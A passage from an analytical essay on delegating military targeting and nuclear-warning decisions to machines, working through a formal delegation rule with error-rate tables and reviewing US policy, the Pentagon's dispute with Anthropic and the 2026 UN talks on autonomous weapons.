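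Other states cannot inspect the software to verify these promises, and a promise about the final decision may not cover the warning that leads to it. A president who has six minutes to act on machine-generated assessments has only the kind of control that the Patriot crew had when it shot down the Tornado. Petrov doubted the warning because he knew the system's weaknesses, and requiring a human decision does not ensure that the person making it has such knowledge.

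### When speed gives leaders more time

Faster software could also have helped in each of these alarms. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose staff need eight minutes to confirm a launch and the forces need ten to carry out an order. Leaders then have 12 minutes to decide. If software cuts confirmation to two minutes, they have 18. Horowitz argues that the extra time could ease the pressure for a hasty strike and let leaders think more carefully instead of relying on intuition.

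Software could also dismiss false alarms faster. In 1979, a program that compared the warning screens with the original sensor data might have found the mismatch within seconds, before any aircraft took off. Such a program would need its own connection to the sensors. In 1980, the sensors worked but the messages were faulty, so a program that read only the messages would have repeated the error.

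Developers would also have to train a learning system on simulated nuclear attacks, because no one has recordings of real ones. Image classifiers have often done badly when conditions differed from their training. Horowitz counters that armed forces want their weapons to work and test nuclear systems with particular care. He also points out that tired or badly trained people make mistakes that software might prevent. Both points favour adding software as a further check while keeping the existing sensors and officers.

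The benefit of faster warning depends on how leaders use the minutes they gain. If they use them to consult advisers and telephone the other side, a crisis becomes safer. If planners instead promise a launch two minutes after detection, faster warning only shortens the time anyone has to discover a mistake. Automatic missile defence is an easier case because shooting down an incoming missile can spare leaders an immediate decision about whether to retaliate for the damage it would have done.

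The satellites and software that warn of a launch can also help find the other side's missile launchers, an effect that is harder to control. Finding a launcher doesn't guarantee destroying it, because one that drives off at 40 km an hour could be anywhere within 20 km after half an hour, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Horowitz thinks such problems make a successful first strike against mobile launchers very difficult, and submarines are harder still to track. But a government that wrongly believes its launchers are exposed has the same reason to keep them ready to fire at short notice as one whose launchers really are exposed.

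## When delegating a decision to a machine pays, and when it does not

Letting a machine act without approval is worthwhile if the benefit of stopping more attacks outweighs the harm of hitting more harmless objects. This is most likely where threats are common and time is short, as when a fast missile heads for a ship in open water. It is unlikely where nearly everything in view is harmless, or where the target will still be there tomorrow. Commanders also have options between approving every shot and requiring no approval, and American policy allows several of them. No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, and UN talks in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate one.

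### The delegation rule

Suppose sensors pick up a contact, an object that nobody has identified yet. Let *q* be the chance that it is hostile, *m* the chance of failing to stop a hostile contact and *f* the chance of attacking a harmless one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the average loss per contact is

*qm* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

The human and the machine each have their own *m* and *f*. Delegation gives the smaller loss when

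*q* × (human *m* − machine *m*) > (1 − *q*) × (machine *f* − human *f*).

The left side is the gain from stopping more hostile contacts, and the right side is the cost of attacking more harmless ones.

In an invented example, a person fails to stop 40 per cent of hostile contacts, mostly because approval comes too late, and attacks 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. A machine fails to stop 10 per cent of hostile contacts and attacks 2 per cent of harmless ones.

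| Hostile among 10,000 contacts | Human: missed + wrongly attacked | Machine: missed + wrongly attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,000 + 25 = 2,025 | 500 + 100 = 600 |
| 476 | 190 + 48 = 238 | 48 + 190 = 238 |
| 10 | 4 + 50 = 54 | 1 + 200 = 201 |

The machine makes less than a third as many mistakes as the person when half the contacts are hostile, but nearly four times as many when one in a thousand is. The two make the same number of mistakes when *q*, the share of contacts that are hostile, is about 0.048, or one in 21. The share over Iraq in 2003 was far lower, at about one flight in 4,500.

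The machine should be compared with a person who has the software's advice, because the usual alternative to delegation is someone who approves or rejects its recommendations. If the machine has lower rates of both kinds of error, it should decide at every value of *q*. Speed matters only when it changes an error rate, as when a late approval lets a missile through.

### Unequal losses, deception and shared errors

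The two mistakes are seldom equally bad. If missing a hostile contact costs *A* and attacking a harmless one costs *B*, delegation pays when

*qA* × (human *m* − machine *m*) > (1 − *q*)*B* × (machine *f* − human *f*).

An enemy can also change the error rates. Suppose it jams the identification replies of friendly aircraft, which raises the machine's *f* from 2 to 20 per cent but leaves the person's unchanged.

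| Situation | Delegation pays if the hostile share exceeds |
|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally bad | 4.8% |
| Missing a hostile contact ten times worse | 0.5% |
| Attacking a harmless contact ten times worse | 33% |
| Equally bad, but jamming raises the machine's *f* to 20% | 39% |

If the jamming fooled the person just as often, both would do worse, but the break-even point would stay at 4.8 per cent because only the difference between their error rates matters. An enemy could also disguise its missiles. If that raised the machine's miss rate to 40 per cent, the same as the person's, delegation would not be worthwhile at any value of *q*.

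The rule uses averages, so it doesn't account for errors that every copy of a system makes at once. Suppose 100 batteries each meet a harmless aircraft, and each has a 2 per cent chance of shooting it down. On average they shoot down two. If their errors are independent, they will shoot down ten or more in about one in 30,000 such trials. If all the batteries run the same software and it fails under the same conditions, they will shoot down none in 49 trials out of 50 and all 100 in the other. An army could find the fault and switch the system off if it lost two aircraft at a time, but it would have no chance to do so before losing 100 at once.

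Human crews share errors too. The Patriot crews, for example, had all learned to trust the system. A software correction can reach every battery overnight, while retraining crews takes months. Still, a force could sensibly require a higher *q* before delegating to 100 identical systems than to one, or run different software in neighbouring batteries.

### When there is no time

Lack of time is the best argument for delegation. In the earlier example of a fast missile, waiting ten seconds for approval leaves the ship no time for a second shot, and 30 per cent of missiles get through instead of 9 per cent. Even if a person never fired at harmless contacts and the machine fired at one in ten of them, delegation would still be the better choice if at least a third of all contacts were missiles. In open water, nearly everything that skims the waves towards a ship at 850 metres per second is a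 missile.

The best objection to delegating urgent decisions is that software can make it seem necessary to fire at once when it isn't. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 felt they had to hurry because their system had mislabelled the aircraft as a missile. A ship can guard against this by judging urgency from measurements such as speed and course, which radar usually measures accurately, and not from the classifier's label alone.

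This argument does not support automatic strikes on fixed sites. A fast missile hits the ship about half a minute after it comes into view unless it is stopped, but a warehouse will still be there tomorrow. Delay doesn't raise a person's *m* in such cases, so delegation saves only labour, while a wrongful attack can kill everyone in a school.

A surprise attack may need to hit hundreds of sites on the first night, before the enemy moves what is inside them. The weapons must land together, but people can approve the targets long beforehand. At a rough estimate of 25 minutes per building, 20 people could fully check 1,000 sites in about 21 hours of work. CENTCOM had kept its list of Iranian targets for years.

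The exception is a fixed site that is about to act, such as a silo preparing to launch. The decision then has to be made before the launch, and the case for delegating it depends on how strong the evidence is that a launch is coming.

### When the link fails

A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive approval, so it can't attack if the rules require approval at that point. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, most uncrewed systems fall out of the sky or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link.

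A drone that loses its operator partway through an attack often has nothing left to decide. If the pilot has already marked a tank, the drone only needs to keep tracking it, whereas a drone searching for a new target has to decide whether an object is a tank, whose it is and who is standing next to it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats "last mile targeting", which covers weapons that lose their operator partway through, separately from weapons that are autonomous for the whole engagement. It argues that criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another.

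The longer it has been since a person last looked, the more likely a machine is to mistake another vehicle for its target. A tank driving at 30 km an hour can cover 300 metres in 36 seconds, about the time a drone needs for its last kilometre, so the tank could be anywhere in an area of 0.3 square kilometres. After 20 minutes it could be anywhere in 314 square kilometres, more than a thousand times as much ground, with correspondingly more lorries, tractors and ambulances to confuse with it.

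Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular group of tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original approval covers searching for each tank, or who would be responsible if the swarm attacked something else.

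A force can also program its drones to abort when the link fails. It then loses a drone and perhaps the target, which is a small loss for most targets but a serious one if the target is a launcher about to fire on a city.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which rule a drone was following. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones hunting retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes.

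### When there are too many targets

CSIS argues that large drone forces will produce more data than people can process and require decisions faster than people can make them. A single strike by a first-person-view drone, which its pilot flies using video from the onboard camera, now takes three to six people. They include the pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so the labour is a serious constraint.

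Most of that labour does not involve choosing targets. Software that navigates, avoids other drones and follows a marked vehicle could let one pilot manage several aircraft while the commander still approves each strike. Saving labour is therefore a good reason to automate flying, but only a weak one to automate the decision to attack.

For planned strikes, the attacker also partly chooses the number of targets. American forces in Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. At 25 minutes each, about 21 people working eight-hour shifts could fully check 400 targets a day, which is a small staff compared with the crews who fly and maintain the aircraft. If software proposes 5,000 targets and people can check only 400, they can start with the most valuable. The other 4,600 are worth less to the attacker, but a mistake among them would do as much harm to civilians as any other.

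Defenders have less choice. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in October 2025, according to CSIS, and 635 drones of all types on one night that December. If those 635 drones arrived evenly over six hours, one would come every 34 seconds, and 20 operators sharing the work would have more than 11 minutes for each. If 60 of them reached a city within two minutes, four crews sharing the work would have eight seconds for each. A large number of targets therefore justifies delegation when they arrive together, because people have too little time to deal with each one, as with a fast missile.

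### When rivals delegate

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement.

This argument has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose two navies each lose ten ships if neither delegates and 14 if both do. If only one delegates, it loses six and its rival loses 18. Whatever its rival does, each navy loses fewer ships by delegating, so both delegate and lose 14 instead of ten.

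The calculation assumes that delegation works. If a navy's automatic weapons also made mistakes that cost it five ships, it would lose 11 by delegating alone and 19 if both sides delegated. It would do better to keep people in charge, losing ten if its rival did the same and 18 if its rival delegated. A rival's decision to delegate doesn't change the machine's error rates, and it affects the rule mainly by reducing the time available, when automatic enemy drones attack faster than people can respond. That is a reason to automate defence against those drones, but it doesn't reduce the time available to check a warehouse before bombing it.

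It is unclear how autonomous Russia's drones are. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous weapon, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS writes in one place that nobody has fielded a drone with end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

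CSIS's recommendation is more cautious than its warning. It wants the United States to experiment with autonomy in its training and exercises before a war forces a decision. Those experiments would help measure *m* and *f* without requiring anyone to use the weapons before the results are in.

### Limits set beforehand

Limits on area, time and target type work mainly by raising *q*. In the last row of the earlier table, ten of the 10,000 contacts are hostile. If a ship's captain lets the machine fire only at low, fast objects heading for the ship in one sector, and nine hostile and nine harmless contacts meet these conditions, half the contacts within the limits are hostile. People decide about all the contacts outside the limits.

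| Who decides | Hostile contacts missed | Harmless contacts attacked |
|---|---|---|
| People, for every contact | 4 | 50 |
| The machine, for every contact | 1 | 200 |
| The machine within the limits, people elsewhere | 1.3 | 50 |

Delegating only within the limits keeps most of the machine's benefit and almost none of its extra harm. The example somewhat favours delegation, because the harmless contacts that meet the conditions are the ones that most resemble missiles, and the machine will probably attack more than 2 per cent of them. But with *q* at one half, delegation within the limits is worthwhile until the machine's *f* exceeds the person's by 30 percentage points.

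The Israeli Harpy drone shows how much the type of target matters. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect and attack enemy radars without an operator. Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, so *q* is high. It would be much lower for a drone programmed to attack any vehicle roughly the size of a tank, and lower still if the drone could search a whole province. Even a correctly identified radar may be beside a hospital, and the drone cannot detect that from the radar's signal.

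An approval can also have a time limit. If the brigade in Just Security's example had limited the swarm's authority to two minutes after the last sighting, the tanks could have moved no more than a kilometre before that authority expired.

Limits have two drawbacks. An enemy who works them out can attack from outside them, and people have to set them before they know exactly what will happen. Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was a limit on target type, but its programmers had written the definition so broadly that a friendly aircraft met it.

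### A veto, or "meaningful human command"

A veto keeps the machine's speed and gives a person a chance to stop mistakes. If an operator stops half of the machine's wrongful attacks and none of its correct ones, the *f* in the first example falls from 2 to 1 per cent, and the break-even share of hostile contacts falls from 4.8 to 1.6 per cent. But the limits of human review apply to vetoes as much as to approvals, and an operator with eight seconds and only the machine's label will stop far fewer than half of the wrongful attacks.

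The same weapon may allow either veto or approval, depending on how it is set. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", Just Security reports, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. A force could therefore require approval on most days and switch to a veto during a mass attack.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) bases the human role on mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the outcome wanted and the risk to accept, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The paper offers this as an alternative to "meaningful human control" over weapons, which many governments and campaigners call for. Hepworth and colleagues think that term assumes that machines can do little alone and that people must micromanage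 them.

The proposal describes well what a commander should settle before giving a machine authority. Its "risk to accept" corresponds to the ratio of *B* to *A* in the rule above. But mission command relies on trust and shared understanding as well as orders. A lieutenant who is sent to attack a barracks and finds children playing outside will know without being told that the commander didn't intend this. The lieutenant can call off the attack or ask for guidance, and can face a court martial for going ahead. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem by answering "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several of the principles. Trust also depends on a subordinate's competence at the task, so the commander still needs to know the machine's error rates for the place where it will operate.

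### Buying time through dispersal and protection

A force can also reduce what it would lose by waiting. Suppose one missile would destroy ten aircraft parked together in the open. If the base spreads them out or shelters them so that a missile destroys only one, the loss from a miss, *A*, falls by nine-tenths. In the first example, that raises the break-even share of hostile contacts from 4.8 to 33 per cent, and in many situations a person again has time to decide. The evacuation of Al Udeid before Iran's attack in June 2025 also reduced the possible loss of life.

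A radar aircraft gives a ship more time to respond by detecting a sea-skimming missile much sooner than the ship's own radar can. Shelters also carry no risk of shooting down an airliner, and they protect against missiles that the software would fail to recognise.

These measures cost money, and dispersed aircraft need more guards, fuel and mechanics. The measures suit air bases, headquarters and launchers, where they also reduce the pressure to strike first in a crisis, but they do little for a city, which can't move.

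### American rules in December 2026

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The latest version that the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed in March is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), dated January 2023. It also covers autonomous functions on armed vehicles and aircraft that people operate remotely or from on board.

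The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which can attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its examples of a group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security infers that "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad, but the directive doesn't specify how narrowly an operator must define a group. A broadly defined group could therefore lower *q* a great deal without changing the weapon's official category.

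All such weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The United States told the UN in 2016 that it had left the phrase flexible on purpose, because the right level depends on the situation. That is defensible, since the delegation rule also produces different results for a ship and a city street. But the phrase doesn't include a method for deciding what level is appropriate, which a flexible standard needs.

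A defence official told NOTUS, an American news outlet, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But the directive permits weapons that, by its own definition, need no further intervention once someone activates them. The official may still be right about current practice for offensive weapons. Just Security knows of no report that American forces have deployed a fully autonomous one, although the Pentagon has not explicitly denied it.

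On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The order calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A weapon that lets a person veto its attacks could meet that definition, so the order doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

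CSIS wants the new version to cover the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. This would close a gap that appears when a program picks a target and assigns it to an ordinary guided missile without anyone's approval, since neither the missile nor a person has selected the target. The change would less clearly have covered the strike on Minab, because people approved that target.

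Congress may put some of these rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise, interrupt and manually control autonomous weapons, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The draft's less dramatic provisions may be more useful. It calls for realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", records of how each system selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon could use these to estimate *m* and *f* and how an opponent changes them. However, the administration has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would run the tests. The House's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. By early December, the two chambers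 had not enacted a common text.

The Pentagon is reorganising itself around these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command this autumn, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is about who may set limits on delegation. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

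Trump's June order went further, requiring that no company be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* connects this clause to the dispute.

In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith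 Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

Each side has a reasonable point. A commander can't rely on a weapon that its supplier might switch off during a battle, and elected governments answer for wars in a way that companies do not. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and "any lawful use" is a very wide permission. A lawful use can still kill more people than a human decision would. The court rulings don't show whether Claude or any other language model is accurate enough to select targets. Published error rates from realistic tests would do more to settle that than a contract clause favoring either side.

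### The UN talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, and its 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument", and put off deciding whether it will be binding (Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

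The CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war covers these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened on the last night. At about 2 a.m. it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result a setback. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward".

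The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist describes these states as supporting an agreement or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment than the headline's "support".

Negotiators also have to decide what to restrict, and no international forum has agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. A ban on every weapon that attacks without further human action could cover ship defences, where the case for delegation is strongest. A rule that required limits on area, time and target type could allow those defences and still forbid drones that search a city for people to attack.

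States that want binding rules could negotiate them outside the CCW, as Løvold urges and as many did for landmines in 1997. This would avoid the Russian and American vetoes, but the treaty would bind neither country unless it joined. Governments that delegate decisions to machines because they expect Russia and the United States to do the same would therefore still have that reason to delegate.
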